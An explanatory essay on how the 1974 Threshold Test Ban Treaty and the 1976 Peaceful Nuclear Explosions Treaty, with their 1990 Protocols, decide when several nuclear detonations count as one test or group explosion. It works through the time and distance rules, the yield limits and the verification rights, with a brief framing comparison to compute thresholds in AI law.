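# Time and Distance Limits That Define One Nuclear Test, and Whether Such Limits Could Define One AI Training Run

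## Why a yield limit has to say what counts as one test

Two treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union forbid any single underground nuclear explosion with a yield above 150 kilotons. The two countries signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT) in 1974 and added the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty (PNET) two years later. Yield is the energy an explosion releases, and a kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT. The TTBT covers weapon tests at declared test sites, and the PNET covers underground nuclear explosions everywhere else, such as those for engineering projects.

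Engineers can set off several nuclear devices at once, so a limit on the yield of "one test" is unclear until someone decides which detonations belong to the same test. Under both treaties, detonations that are close enough together in time and distance now count as one test, and their yields are added up. Lawmakers have since faced a related problem with artificial intelligence. Several AI laws attach duties to models whose training took more than a set number of arithmetic operations, and a developer can spread that training over many months, with pauses, and over more than one data centre.

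### How the limit came about

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom gave up nuclear testing in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Underground tests stayed lawful as long as no radioactive debris crossed the testing country's borders. A full ban had been under negotiation since 1958, but the talks kept failing over verification. The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1976), a US government briefing issued when both treaties were ready for the Senate, gives the American side of that dispute. In many cases seismologists could not tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The United States had spent more than $300 million on the problem in a decade and still believed that some on-site inspections were necessary, while the Soviet Union maintained that none were.

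A ceiling on yield is easier to check than a ban, because a very large explosion is hard to miss. It also required the two governments to give up less by the 1970s than it would have earlier. According to *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (Timerbaev, 2007), a historical account by a Soviet arms-control diplomat, missiles had begun to carry several warheads, each with its own target, which greatly reduced the need for tests of extremely high yield. Both sides also wanted an agreement to further détente. They decided to have a treaty ready for President Nixon's visit to the Soviet Union in the summer of 1974 and to leave the yield limit to be settled at the summit. The limit they chose, 150 kilotons, was a real restriction, because both countries had carried out many tests above it in the preceding ten years.

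Article I of the TTBT prohibits "any underground nuclear weapon test having a yield exceeding 150 kilotons". Article III exempts explosions for peaceful purposes and leaves them to a later agreement. Without such an agreement, a government could have developed a 500-kiloton warhead and described the work as civil engineering, because a nuclear device for digging a reservoir uses essentially the same technology as a weapon. Negotiators therefore worked out the PNET in six rounds of talks over 18 months. It sets the same 150-kiloton ceiling for any individual peaceful explosion.

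The location of an explosion determines which treaty covers it. Under the TTBT's original Protocol, an annex with the same legal force as the treaty, every underground nuclear explosion at a declared test site counts as a weapon test, whatever its purpose. The PNET covers every underground nuclear explosion elsewhere. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* explains that, under an agreed statement, testing a new nuclear explosive is not a "peaceful application", so it must take place at a weapon test site under the weapon-test rules. In 1976 the PNET mattered mostly for Soviet projects, because the United States had carried out no peaceful nuclear explosions for several years and planned none.

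### Three devices of 60 kilotons

Suppose a government puts three 60-kiloton devices into three holes at its test site and fires them at the same moment. If each device counts as a separate test, all three tests are under the treaty's 150-kiloton limit. If the three count as one test, its yield is 180 kilotons, which is 30 over the limit. The explosions are the same either way, so whether the government broke the treaty depends on how "test" is defined.

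Both simple definitions of one test fail. If every device counted as a separate test, a government could lawfully fire ten 140-kiloton devices at once and release 1,400 kilotons. If all the explosions at a site were added together, with no time limit, the third 60-kiloton explosion there would be a violation even if it came five years after the first. A workable rule has to draw a line between these two extremes, and wherever the line is, the rule will count some pair of explosions as one test and a nearly identical pair as two.

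The choice matters for a second reason, because Article I also obliges each party to keep the number of its tests to a minimum. Counting the three devices as one test instead of three lowers the number of tests but raises the yield measured against the limit, so no definition is stricter under both rules.

The ceiling was meant to stop either side from developing new and larger warheads. A designer who wants to know whether a 180-kiloton warhead works learns little from three 60-kiloton explosions, so the reason to worry about the three small devices is what the other government can measure.

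### Two ways to measure yield

Teleseismic measurement estimates the yield of an underground explosion from the seismic waves recorded at stations thousands of kilometres away. Larger explosions produce stronger waves, but the signal also depends on the ground at the test site. The same explosion produces a different signal in dense rock than in porous rock, and in wet rock than in dry. The 1974 Protocol therefore required each side to give the other geological data on its testing areas, along with the yield, time, depth and position of two tests in each distinct area. The yields of those tests had to be as close as possible to 150 kilotons, and at least 15 kilotons. The other side could then work out how strong a signal a known yield produced in that area's rock.

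Hydrodynamic measurement is done at the test site. Just after a detonation, a shock wave travels outward through the rock, and it travels faster if the explosion is larger. Specialists lower a sensor into the ground near the device, record how far the front of the wave moves over time, and calculate the yield from that record. The method depends much less on distant signals and assumptions about the rock they pass through, but it is politically difficult because one government has to let the other's staff and equipment onto the site before the explosion.

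Distant seismic instruments register only the total yield of a group of explosions, as the briefing in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library points out, while instruments at the site can measure each device's yield. A foreign seismologist who calculates a yield of 180 kilotons may have detected three 60-kiloton devices or one 180-kiloton device. A government that had fired the one large device could therefore claim to have fired three smaller ones, and nobody abroad could easily prove otherwise.

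Adding the yields together removes that excuse. If simultaneous explosions count as one test, a total of 180 kilotons is a violation however the yield was divided among the devices, and a distant measurement is enough to allege it. But the rule also forbids the harmless case, in which all three devices really were small. For peaceful explosions, the two governments instead agreed in the PNET to permit a group total above 150 kilotons if the other side can identify each explosion and determine its yield. According to the briefing, the central task of those procedures is to make sure that no single device exceeds the limit.

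### The definition came in 1990

None of this reasoning appears in the weapon-test treaty of 1974. Neither the treaty nor its original Protocol defines "test". The Protocol's five paragraphs cover what data the parties exchange and when, new test sites, the confinement of tests to declared areas, and the status of explosions at those sites. They set no time interval or distance within which the yields of separate explosions would be added together.

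The fifth paragraph comes closest. It provides that "all underground nuclear explosions at the specified test sites" count as weapon tests. A lawyer for the government with the three devices could argue from this that each explosion is a separate test. The paragraph on calibration would help a little, since it refers to the yield, depth and coordinates of a test as if a test had one of each. This is weak support for a rule, because the fifth paragraph settles which of the two treaties applies to an explosion, and the calibration paragraph may have been written with only the ordinary case of a single device in mind. The 1974 text gives no clear answer for the three-device case.

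The two governments had noticed the problem by 1976. Article II of the PNET defines a "group explosion" using gaps of at most five seconds between successive explosions and links of at most 40 kilometres between their locations. The governments wrote nothing comparable for weapon tests until the Protocol of 1990. The rule that people now quote, with its limit of 0.1 second and its circle two kilometres across, comes from that Protocol and does not date from 1974.

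| | TTBT | PNET |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | 3 July 1974 | 28 May 1976 |
| Limit applies from | 31 March 1976 | 31 March 1976 |
| Rule for several explosions | Protocol of 1990 | Treaty text of 1976 |
| Signature of the new Protocol | 1 June 1990 | 1 June 1990 |
| Entry into force | 11 December 1990 | 11 December 1990 |

The gap of more than fourteen years between the start of the limit and its entry into force had to do with verification. The United States held the TTBT back until the PNET was finished, and President Ford sent both to the Senate in July 1976, but they then stalled. In the meantime both governments declared that they would respect the 150-kiloton limit, so from 31 March 1976 it was in effect a political promise. Before ratification, the two countries had to agree on how to check each other's yields. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) credits the breakthrough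 to the Joint Verification Experiments, in which each side's specialists assessed the other's measuring methods.

Negotiations on new Protocols ran from November 1987 to May 1990. President Bush told the Senate that the new Protocols entirely replace the original ones and provide for hydrodynamic measurement (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990). The definition of a weapon test therefore came in the same document as the right to measure at the site.

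### Where the treaties stand in 2026

Both treaties are still in force. Each has a five-year term that renews automatically unless one party gives notice at least six months before the term ends. Counting from 11 December 1990, the eighth term began in December 2025, and the Congressional Research Service (2025) listed the United States as a party to the TTBT that month. Neither side may terminate the PNET while the TTBT is in force.

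The United States also treats Russia, as the Soviet Union's successor, as bound by the TTBT. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) quotes a 2020 State Department report that concluded Russia had carried out experiments with some nuclear yield, and raised concerns about Russia's duty under the treaty to notify the United States. Those concerns presuppose that the treaty is still in force, although the experiments in dispute were far too small to breach its 150-kiloton limit.

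*Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Rusten 2026) reports that the Soviet Union carried out its last test in October 1990, some weeks before the TTBT entered into force, and that the last American test was in 1992. The yield limit and the 1990 definition have therefore applied only to acknowledged American tests, and for less than two years. There is almost no record of how the two governments would have argued over a doubtful case.

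That could change. In October 2025 President Trump wrote that he had ordered the testing of nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, and President Putin responded by telling his military to prepare options. The US energy secretary said within days that the American tests would not involve nuclear explosions, but Rusten considers the question open. If either country resumed large underground tests, the 150-kiloton limit and its counting rule would apply from the first test, though China, which never joined the TTBT, would not be bound by them.

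The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 was meant to end nuclear testing altogether. It is not in force because nine of the 44 countries whose ratification it requires have not ratified it or, in Russia's case, have withdrawn their ratification (The Korea Times, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026). The treaty's first article, reprinted in *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026), forbids every nuclear explosion, so the three 60-kiloton devices would violate it whether they counted as one test or three. A total ban needs only an understanding of what a nuclear explosion is, not a rule for adding yields together. The negotiators settled on any self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction.

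## The weapon-test rule of 0.1 second and two kilometres

Timerbaev recalls that negotiators wrote the 1974 weapon-test treaty and its Protocol in about three weeks. The Protocol that replaced theirs in 1990 is far longer and opens with 32 definitions. Paragraphs 2, 3 and 4 of Section I define what counts as one test (*Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*, 1974).

Paragraph 2 defines a test as either a single underground nuclear explosion at a test site, or two or more explosions there "within an area delineated by a circle having a diameter of two kilometers" and "within a total period of time of 0.1 second". The yield of the test is "the aggregate yield of all explosions in the test". Paragraph 3 defines an explosion as "the release of nuclear energy from an explosive canister", and paragraph 4 defines a canister as "the container or covering for one or more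 nuclear explosives".

Under this rule, the government with three 60-kiloton devices would clearly break the treaty by firing all three together inside the circle, which the 1974 text had left in doubt.

The phrase "at a test site" limits the definition to three areas that the Protocol names: the Nevada Test Site in the United States, and Novaya Zemlya and Semipalatinsk in the Soviet Union. A government that adds a site or moves a boundary must give 12 months' notice before the first test on the new ground. The boundary also matters when two devices fire together, one 500 metres inside the site and the other 500 metres outside it. Both fit easily into the circle, but the explosion outside the boundary is not "at a test site", so its yield does not count towards the test. The PNET covers that explosion if its purpose is peaceful, and a weapon test there would be a violation whatever its yield.

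### The canister as the unit

The smallest unit in the definition is the canister, which may hold several nuclear devices. Two devices in one canister make one explosion. The definition of an explosion has no time limit, but it hardly needs one. In the Protocol's standard arrangement, a canister is at most 12 metres long and three metres wide, so the detonation of one device would destroy its neighbour almost at once. Both devices therefore have to fire at practically the same instant to work.

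A state cannot evade the cap by packing devices together. Two 80-kiloton devices in one canister make a single explosion of 160 kilotons, which exceeds the limit even without the clause on aggregate yield. If the same two devices are fired together in separate canisters 50 metres apart, they make two explosions but still one test of 160 kilotons. The number of holes makes no difference either, since one shaft or tunnel may contain several canisters.

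Judging by the rules for foreign inspectors, the negotiators probably counted canisters because an inspector beside the shaft can count them without looking inside. Inspectors may measure and examine the entire outside of each canister, obtain photographs of it and keep it in view while workers place it and fill the space around it, but they have no right to see the inside. Counting devices would have required knowledge of the weapon's internal design, which both governments guarded closely.

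Other parts of the Protocol use the same unit. Once the verifying side (the government that checks the test) announces that it will make hydrodynamic measurements, the testing side must immediately report any increase in the number of canisters or holes. If the verifying side believes that the change would significantly limit its rights, and the two governments cannot agree on a new schedule within 15 days, the test cannot take place until at least 180 days after the report. Placing another device inside a canister has no such effect, as long as the outside of the canister and the declared planned yield stay the same.

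### A total period of 0.1 second

The word "total" means that the 0.1 second runs from the first explosion in a test to the last, however many come in between. This is a total-span rule, under which events count as one only if they all fit inside one fixed interval. A successive-gap rule, such as the one in the PNET, joins events as long as each follows soon enough after the previous one, so the whole series can last much longer than any single gap.

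The two kinds of rule can give very different results. If five 40-kiloton devices inside the circle were fired 0.06 second apart, the last would explode 0.24 second after the first. A successive-gap rule with a limit of 0.1 second would count all five as one test of 200 kilotons. Under the total-span rule, no test would exceed 80 kilotons, because no interval of 0.1 second would contain more than two of the explosions.

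The 0.1-second interval can begin with any explosion, so one can check a series by sliding a window of that length along it and seeing which explosions fall inside.

If the three 60-kiloton devices explode at 0, 0.04 and 0.09 second, they all fall within the window and count as one test of 180 kilotons. If the last one explodes at 0.11 second instead, the window can hold only two of them, and the largest possible test is 120 kilotons. The delay of 0.02 second brings the devices under the cap. However, another rule requires the other government's agreement to verification measures when two tests with planned yields above 35 kilotons are less than two seconds apart.

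The definition is ambiguous when explosions meet its limits in pairs but not as a whole group. For example, three 70-kiloton devices might explode at 0, 0.06 and 0.12 second. The second explosion could be paired with either the first or the third, but those two are 0.12 second apart, so all three cannot form one test. The definition does not specify which pair to count as one test. Here the choice does not affect compliance with the cap, because either pairing gives one test of 140 kilotons and one of 70.

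When the yields are unequal, the choice of grouping can decide whether a violation took place. Suppose devices of 60, 80 and 90 kilotons fire in that order at the same three times. If the first two explosions form a test, its yield is 140 kilotons and the remaining test's is 90, so both are lawful. If the last two form a test, its yield is 170 kilotons, which is over the limit.

One way to resolve this is to treat every set of explosions that meets the definition as a test. Article I prohibits "any" test above 150 kilotons, and the 80- and 90-kiloton explosions are close enough in time and place to count as one 170-kiloton test. On this reading the government has broken the treaty, even though the 80-kiloton explosion could also be paired with the 60-kiloton one to make a 140-kiloton test.

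That reading works for a cap, because the other side needs to find only one set of explosions above the limit, but it works badly for counting tests. By 1 June each year, each government has to tell the other how many tests above 35 and above 50 kilotons it expects to carry out in the next calendar year, and a sensible total puts each explosion in only one test. A government could start with the earliest explosion, group it with any others in the following 0.1 second, and start again with the next explosion after that. For the devices of 60, 80 and 90 kilotons, this method produces the two lawful tests. But the Protocol does not prescribe it, and the government that fired the devices would have an obvious reason to propose it. The stricter reading has better support in the text, at least for the cap, because the definition makes no exception for an explosion that already belongs to another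 test.

### Fitting explosions into the circle

The circle is also a total-span rule, applied to distance. It has no fixed centre, so explosions meet the condition if a circle two kilometres across, placed anywhere on the site, can contain them all. Two explosions meet it if they are no more than two kilometres apart.

With three explosions, it is not enough to check the distance between each pair. Suppose they are at the corners of a triangle whose sides are all two kilometres long. Any two of them fit into the circle. The smallest circle around all three, however, has its centre in the middle of the triangle, and the distance from there to each corner is the length of a side divided by the square root of three:

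radius = 2 ÷ √3 ≈ 1.155 km, so diameter ≈ 2.31 km

That is 310 metres too wide, so the three explosions cannot count as one test. The largest equilateral triangle that fits in a circle with a radius of one kilometre has sides of √3, or about 1.73, kilometres.

Three explosions in a straight line can be further apart than three in an equilateral triangle and still fit inside the two-kilometre circle. The circle contains all three if the outer two are exactly two kilometres apart and the third is between them. Whether a group of explosions fits therefore depends on its shape as well as its greatest width.

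| Arrangement | Greatest distance between two explosions | Smallest circle around all | Fits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three in a straight line | 2.00 km | 2.00 km | Yes |
| Equilateral triangle, sides of 1.73 km | 1.73 km | 2.00 km | Yes |
| Equilateral triangle, sides of 1.90 km | 1.90 km | 2.19 km | No |
| Equilateral triangle, sides of 2.00 km | 2.00 km | 2.31 km | No |
| Square, sides of 1.41 km | 2.00 km | 2.00 km | Yes |
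| Square, sides of 1.50 km | 2.12 km | 2.12 km | No |

By Jung's theorem in geometry, if no two explosions are more than 1.73 kilometres apart, they all fit into the circle, whatever their number or arrangement. If any two are more than two kilometres apart, they cannot all fit. Someone has to draw the circle only when the largest distance between any two explosions falls between those limits.

The problem of overlapping pairs comes up here too. If three devices fire simultaneously at the corners of the two-kilometre triangle, each pair fits into the circle but the three together do not, and there is no earliest explosion to start from. If each device yields 60 kilotons, every pair adds up to 120, which is under the limit. If each yields 80, every pair adds up to 160, so the government has broken the limit whichever pair forms the test.

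The definition is also less exact about depth than it could have been. An "area" inside a circle suggests horizontal distances. Two devices 1.99 kilometres apart on a map, with one 300 metres deeper than the other, are 2.01 kilometres apart in a straight line, so they belong to one test only if depth is ignored. The Protocol is more exact about a reference test, which helps to calibrate measurements of an unusual test. There it specifies the "horizontal separation" between emplacement points, where the centres of the canisters lie in their holes. The natural reading of the definition is that the circle is also measured horizontally between emplacement points, though paragraph 2 does not mention them.

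The routine notices are too coarse to show whether a close case meets the definition. The testing side gives the location of a test to the nearest minute of latitude and longitude. A minute of latitude is about 1.85 kilometres, nearly the width of the circle. Afterwards the testing side reports the time of the test to the nearest 0.1 second, which is the full permitted interval. The verifying side gets much better data when it makes hydrodynamic measurements. It then receives a detailed map of the area around the entrance to each hole and, on request, an electrical pulse that marks the moment of each explosion to within one microsecond.

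### Rights that depend on the aggregate yield

In 1974 a test's aggregate yield would have mattered only for the 150-kiloton cap. The Soviet weapons ministry and the Ministry of Defence had wanted a more elaborate scheme. According to Timerbaev, it was a quota of one or two explosions above a megaton (1,000 kilotons), three or four of 500 kilotons, and so on downwards. Under such a quota, whether several devices counted as one large test or several small ones would have mattered at every level. The American delegation would not discuss specific numbers, and the Soviet diplomats knew the scheme would need stricter monitoring than their government would accept.

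The 1990 Protocol added two lower levels, at 35 and 50 kilotons. They give the verifying side rights to inspect a test or measure its yield, but they don't forbid anything. They apply to the planned yield of the whole test, whereas the cap applies to its actual yield.

| Planned aggregate yield | Rights of the verifying side |
|---|---|
| 35 kilotons or less | No regular right to inspect or measure |
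| Above 35, up to 50 kilotons | On-site inspection for each explosion |
| Above 50, up to 150 kilotons | Hydrodynamic measurement of each explosion, or on-site inspection instead; also seismic measurement at designated stations in the testing country |

These rights apply to tests from 29 June 1991, 200 days after the treaty entered into force. At least 200 days before such a test, the testing side must declare whether the planned yield exceeds 35 kilotons and whether it exceeds 50, but it need not state the yield itself. The verifying side then has 20 days to announce which of its rights it will use.

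Because yields within a test are added together, a group of small explosions can give the verifying side rights that it would not regularly have for each one alone. If three 15-kiloton devices explode on different days, the verifying side has no regular right to inspect any of them. If they explode within 0.1 second inside the circle, they form a 45-kiloton test, and inspectors may examine the conditions for all three. Three 20-kiloton devices exploded in the same way form a 60-kiloton test, and the verifying side may measure the yield of each explosion.

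If the total planned yield of a test exceeds 50 kilotons, foreign specialists may measure every explosion in it, however small. A test with one 50-kiloton canister and one five-kiloton canister has a planned yield of 55 kilotons, so they may measure both. The detailed rules cover this case with a procedure for explosions "having a planned yield of 50 kilotons or less".

For a standard test, the testing side drills or digs a second hole about 11 metres from each hole that contains a canister. The foreign specialists install up to six sensing cables in each second hole to track the shock wave. This gives them a separate yield for each canister, and they can add up the yields and compare the total with the cap.

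Grouping explosions also affects a smaller set of rights that the Protocol grants when a government carries out few large tests. In each of the first five calendar years after the treaty entered into force, the verifying side could measure two of the highest-yield tests if the other government carried out fewer than two above 50 kilotons. Since then, the right has covered one test in any year without a test above 50 kilotons. For example, a government might plan six 20-kiloton explosions for one year and no others. If it carries them out as six separate tests, the verifying side may measure one. If it fires them in two groups of three, each within 0.1 second and inside the two-kilometre circle, they count as two 60-kiloton tests, and the verifying side may measure all six explosions.

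The lower levels exist mainly to protect the 150-kiloton cap. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test-Ban Treaty (TTBT)* (1990), written while the Senate was considering the new Protocols, explains why. A government can weaken the seismic signal of a large explosion by setting it off in a big underground cavity or in porous rock, but inspectors would notice either. To keep them away, the government would have to declare a yield of 35 kilotons or less, or not announce the test at all, and then make the explosion look that small from a distance. Without the inspection right, it would only need to reduce the apparent yield to about 150 kilotons.

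The committee considered how the Soviet Union might hide a 300-kiloton explosion in this way. Secretly digging a large enough cavity would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and take years, and the United States might still discover it. The Protocol also restricts declared tests in large cavities. The two governments must agree on how to verify any test with a planned yield above 35 kilotons before it takes place in a cavity of more than 20,000 cubic metres, the volume of a sphere about 34 metres across.

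The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that the 35- and 50-kiloton levels would be harder to monitor than the 150-kiloton cap, and that the Soviet Union might find ways around them if it only wanted to keep Americans away from a test well below the cap. The testing side decides what planned yield to declare, and a false declaration about a 45-kiloton test would break the Protocol even though the test was far below the cap.

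## The peaceful-explosion rule of five seconds and 40 kilometres

Engineers digging a canal with nuclear explosives need a row of charges that go off almost together, because a single charge leaves a round crater. The PNET allows groups of explosions because Soviet planners wanted to dig part of a canal this way to carry water from northern rivers to the Caspian Sea.

Article II(c) of the PNET defines a "group explosion" as two or more individual explosions with no more than five seconds between successive explosions. It must also be possible to connect the emplacement points of all the explosives by straight lines, each joining two emplacement points and none longer than 40 kilometres.

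Both conditions limit the gap between one explosion and another, but not the duration or length of the whole group. The PNET therefore uses a successive-gap rule for both time and distance, whereas the weapon-test rule is a total-span rule for both.

### Eleven charges in a line

Suppose a government places eleven charges in a straight line, 40 kilometres apart, and fires them from one end to the other at intervals of 4.9 seconds. Each interval is under five seconds and each charge is within 40 kilometres of the next, so the eleven charges count as one group explosion, which lasts 49 seconds and is 400 kilometres long.

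If the government instead waits 5.1 seconds between the sixth charge and the seventh, it carries out two group explosions, one of six charges and one of five. The first and sixth charges are in the same group even though they explode 24.5 seconds apart, while the sixth and seventh, only 5.1 seconds apart, are not. A gap of 40.1 kilometres between the sixth and seventh charges would also split the group in two.

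The limits of five seconds and 40 kilometres are much larger than those for weapon tests, but the form of the rule matters as much as the numbers. If the PNET had required all the explosions in a group to fit into a single five-second period and a single circle 40 kilometres across, no group in this example could contain more than two charges.

| Rule applied to the eleven charges | Most charges that count as one |
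|---|---|
| PNET: gaps of up to 5 seconds, links of up to 40 km | 11 |
| Same numbers as a total span: all within 5 seconds and a circle 40 km across | 2 |
| Weapon-test rule: all within 0.1 second and a circle 2 km across | 1 |

### How groups join and separate

The successive-gap rule avoids the problem of overlapping pairs in the weapon-test definition. If three charges close to each other explode at 0, 4 and 8 seconds, the second is within five seconds of both others. A five-second limit on the total span would force someone to choose which one to group it with. All three form one group under the PNET.

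If two groups of any size share an explosion, they also meet the definition when combined, because the shared explosion connects them in both time and space. Each explosion therefore belongs to only one largest possible group, which leaves the governments no choice of groupings to argue over. A smaller set within that group may also fit the definition, but its yield is lower, so only the largest group's total needs to be checked against the limit.

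The disadvantage is that a small extra explosion can merge two large ones into one group. Suppose two 100-kiloton charges are 70 kilometres apart and explode two seconds apart. They are too far apart to form a group, so they count as two individual explosions. If the government adds a one-kiloton charge halfway between them and fires it one second after the first, each large charge is 35 kilometres from the small one, and the three form a group of 201 kilotons. Under a total-span rule, an extra charge could never merge the two large ones, since they would still be 70 kilometres apart.

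The charges do not have to explode in the order in which they are laid out. The first charge to explode may be 80 kilometres from the second, as long as a third one between them connects the two and explodes soon enough. But the same set of explosions has to satisfy both conditions. Suppose the link between the sixth and seventh of the eleven charges is 41 kilometres long, and the government fires the charges alternately from the two sides of that break, still every 4.9 seconds. No group can include charges from both sides, and successive explosions on the same side are 9.8 seconds apart, which is too long. The charges therefore count as eleven individual explosions, although they would have formed a single group if that link had been one kilometre shorter.

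Each straight line must join two emplacement points, so charges cannot be connected through an empty point between them. For example, three charges at the corners of a triangle with sides of 60 kilometres are each about 35 kilometres from its centre, but without a charge at the centre they do not form a group. The lines run between points underground, so differences in depth count, unlike in the natural reading of the weapon-test circle, but they hardly matter at this scale. For two charges 40 kilometres apart on the map, a 300-metre difference in depth lengthens the line by about one metre.

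The treaty defines an "explosive" as any device, mechanism or system that produces an individual explosion, but it does not define an individual explosion. Two devices in one canister could therefore be two explosives or one "system". The weapon-test Protocol counts canisters, so the question does not arise there. Under the PNET, the answer rarely affects the group total, which includes both yields either way, but it could determine whether a single explosion exceeds 150 kilotons. The PNET's 1990 Protocol refers throughout to the canister that contains "an explosive", so its drafters seem to have assumed one explosive in each.

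### The limits on yield

Article III of the PNET sets three yield limits. No individual explosion may exceed 150 kilotons, whether or not it belongs to a group. The aggregate yield of a group may not exceed 150 kilotons unless the other side can identify each explosion in it and determine its yield. Even then, the group's aggregate yield may not exceed 1,500 kilotons.

| Charges fired as one group | Aggregate yield | Result under Article III |
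|---|---|---|
| Two of 70 kilotons | 140 kilotons | Lawful |
| One of 160 and one of 10 kilotons | 170 kilotons | Unlawful, because one explosion exceeds 150 kilotons |
| Three of 60 kilotons | 180 kilotons | Lawful only if the other side can identify and measure each explosion |
| Ten of 150 kilotons | 1,500 kilotons | Lawful only if the other side can identify and measure each explosion |
| Eleven of 150 kilotons | 1,650 kilotons | Unlawful |

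The government with three 60-kiloton devices may not fire them as one weapon test, but it could lawfully fire them together for an engineering project elsewhere, provided that foreign specialists could identify and measure each explosion. In this respect, group status permits a total yield that the weapon-test rule forbids.

Counting as a group also places a burden on the government. If the same three devices counted as three individual explosions, nobody would add up their yields, and the government would owe the other side only the verification that applies to a 60-kiloton explosion. As a group, they are lawful only if the other side can tell the explosions apart and measure each one. A larger group must also stay within the 1,500-kiloton ceiling, which does not apply to a series of separate explosions.

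The ceiling limits a group's total yield but not its number of explosions. Since no single explosion may exceed 150 kilotons, a group needs at least ten charges to reach 1,500 kilotons, but it may have many more. A hundred charges of 15 kilotons would also total 1,500. At the maximum spacing of five seconds and 40 kilometres between successive charges, they would explode over more than eight minutes along a line of 3,960 kilometres.

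The 1,500-kiloton group limit seems to have come from bargaining. In June 1975, Kissinger (1975), in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger) to President Ford*, asked for approval of new instructions to the American negotiators. They would keep proposing a limit of 500 kilotons for a group of excavation charges, but could privately offer 1,000 kilotons if the Soviet side accepted 150 kilotons for each device. Soviet negotiators had said that they needed individual charges of several hundred kilotons, preferably 500, for their canal. In the treaty, the Soviet Union gave up those large charges and obtained a group limit 500 kilotons higher than the private American offer.

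The condition that the other side must be able to identify and measure each explosion also resembles the American instructions. *National Security Decision Memorandum 297* (1975), which contains the instructions President Ford approved, allowed negotiators to accept up to 500 kilotons for a group of contained explosions (those meant to stay underground without digging a crater). They could do so only if agreed procedures made it possible to identify each explosion and measure its yield adequately. The treaty applies a similar condition to every group above 150 kilotons, including groups for excavation.

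Even the higher limit was only half of what Soviet engineers had planned for one group. Nordyke (1979) reports in *Estimates of the Nuclear Design Requirement for the Pechora-Kama Canal Project* that a Soviet scientist had described about 250 charges, fired in groups of up to 20 with a total of 3,000 kilotons per group. Soviet officials privately put the total for the canal at 36,000 kilotons, which would take at least 24 groups under the treaty. The limit on each device was less of an obstacle, because Nordyke calculated that charges of 150 kilotons or less would be enough under most assumptions. He put the distance between neighbouring charges at a few hundred metres in most cases. All the charges in a row would easily have met the distance condition, so only a pause of more than five seconds could have separated one group from the next.

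### The steps in the 1976 Protocol

The PNET's original 1976 Protocol specified what the other side could do at each level of planned aggregate yield. It never entered into force, so it is now only of historical interest.

For explosions of up to 100 kilotons, the other side received data but could not send observers. The government conducting an explosion always had to give notice of its purpose, location, date, total yield and rock type. Above 50 kilotons, it also had to provide the number of charges, the yield and relative position of each, and the intervals between them. Above 75 kilotons, it had to add a detailed description of the geology.

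Observers could attend explosions between 100 and 150 kilotons if the two governments agreed that their presence would help confirm the yield. They could examine rock samples, watch workers place the charges and check that the site looked consistent with the stated engineering project.

For a group explosion above 150 kilotons, observers had the right to attend and make a hydrodynamic measurement of each explosion in the group. The Protocol included formulas for the spacing and timing of the charges, so that one explosion would not spoil the measurement of another.

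Above 500 kilotons, the observers could also set up a local seismic network, a temporary array of seismometers around the charges, to help detect a hidden explosive. The hydrodynamic sensors went into the same holes as the declared charges, so they could not measure a charge in an undeclared hole. The U.S. Department of State's *Telegram 95986 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva*, a briefing on the new treaty for American allies, explains that a hidden explosive was more of a risk in a group of 500 to 1,500 kilotons than in a smaller one.

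All of these measures would have applied to a group of eleven 130-kiloton charges, which total 1,430 kilotons. The observers could have installed up to 16 seismic stations, five more than the number of charges. Up to 21 observers could have been present and stayed for eight days after it was safe to return to the site.

### "Not more than five" explosions

One clause in Article I of the 1976 Protocol is easy to misread as limiting every large group to five explosions, all of them small. It says that a group with a planned aggregate yield above 500 kilotons "shall not include more than five individual explosions", followed by a comma and "each of which has a planned yield not exceeding 50 kilotons".

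That reading cannot be right, because five explosions of at most 50 kilotons each total at most 250 kilotons, and the clause applies only from 500 kilotons. Reading it as a limit of five explosions of any size also fails. Five explosions of 150 kilotons total 750, so the treaty's ceiling of 1,500 kilotons would have no purpose.

The clause makes sense only if it allows a group above 500 kilotons to include at most five explosions of 50 kilotons or less, along with any number of larger ones that the other limits allow. Ten explosions of 150 kilotons satisfy the clause because none is 50 kilotons or less. Eight explosions of 100 kilotons and five of 20 also satisfy it, with a total of 900 kilotons. Adding a sixth 20-kiloton explosion would violate it, although the total would rise only to 920 kilotons.

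The clause indirectly limited the number of explosions in a group above 500 kilotons. All but five had to exceed 50 kilotons each, and at most 29 explosions of that size could fit under the 1,500-kiloton limit, so a group could contain no more than 34. The hundred charges of 15 kilotons, which Article III permits if the other side can measure them, would have broken this clause of the Protocol.

The Protocol gives no reason for the clause. The reason probably also concerned hidden explosions, since a small undeclared explosion is easier to notice when few declared ones are small.

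### What replaced those steps in 1990

The 1990 Protocol to the PNET did not change the treaty's definition of a group or its three limits, but it gave the other side stronger rights at lower yields, with levels set at 35, 50 and 150 kilotons.

| Planned aggregate yield of the group | 1976 Protocol (never in force) | 1990 Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| 35 kilotons or less | Data only | No regular right to inspect or measure |
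| Above 35, up to 50 kilotons | Data only | On-site inspection |
| Above 50, up to 100 kilotons | More detailed data | Hydrodynamic measurement of each explosion, or on-site inspection instead |
| Above 100, up to 150 kilotons | Observers if both governments agree | Hydrodynamic measurement of each explosion, or on-site inspection instead |
| Above 150, up to 500 kilotons | Observers and hydrodynamic measurement of each explosion | Allowed only under specially agreed procedures; local seismic network alongside hydrodynamic measurement |
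| Above 500, up to 1,500 kilotons | The same, with a local seismic network | The same as from 150 to 500 kilotons |

The 1990 Protocol makes the permission for groups above 150 kilotons harder to use than it was under the 1976 Protocol. The 1976 Protocol already contained the procedures for measuring each charge, so a government that followed them could go ahead. Under the 1990 Protocol, the two governments must first agree on specific procedures for identifying each explosion and determining its yield. If they do not agree, the group may not exceed 150 kilotons, so each government can in effect block the other's larger groups.

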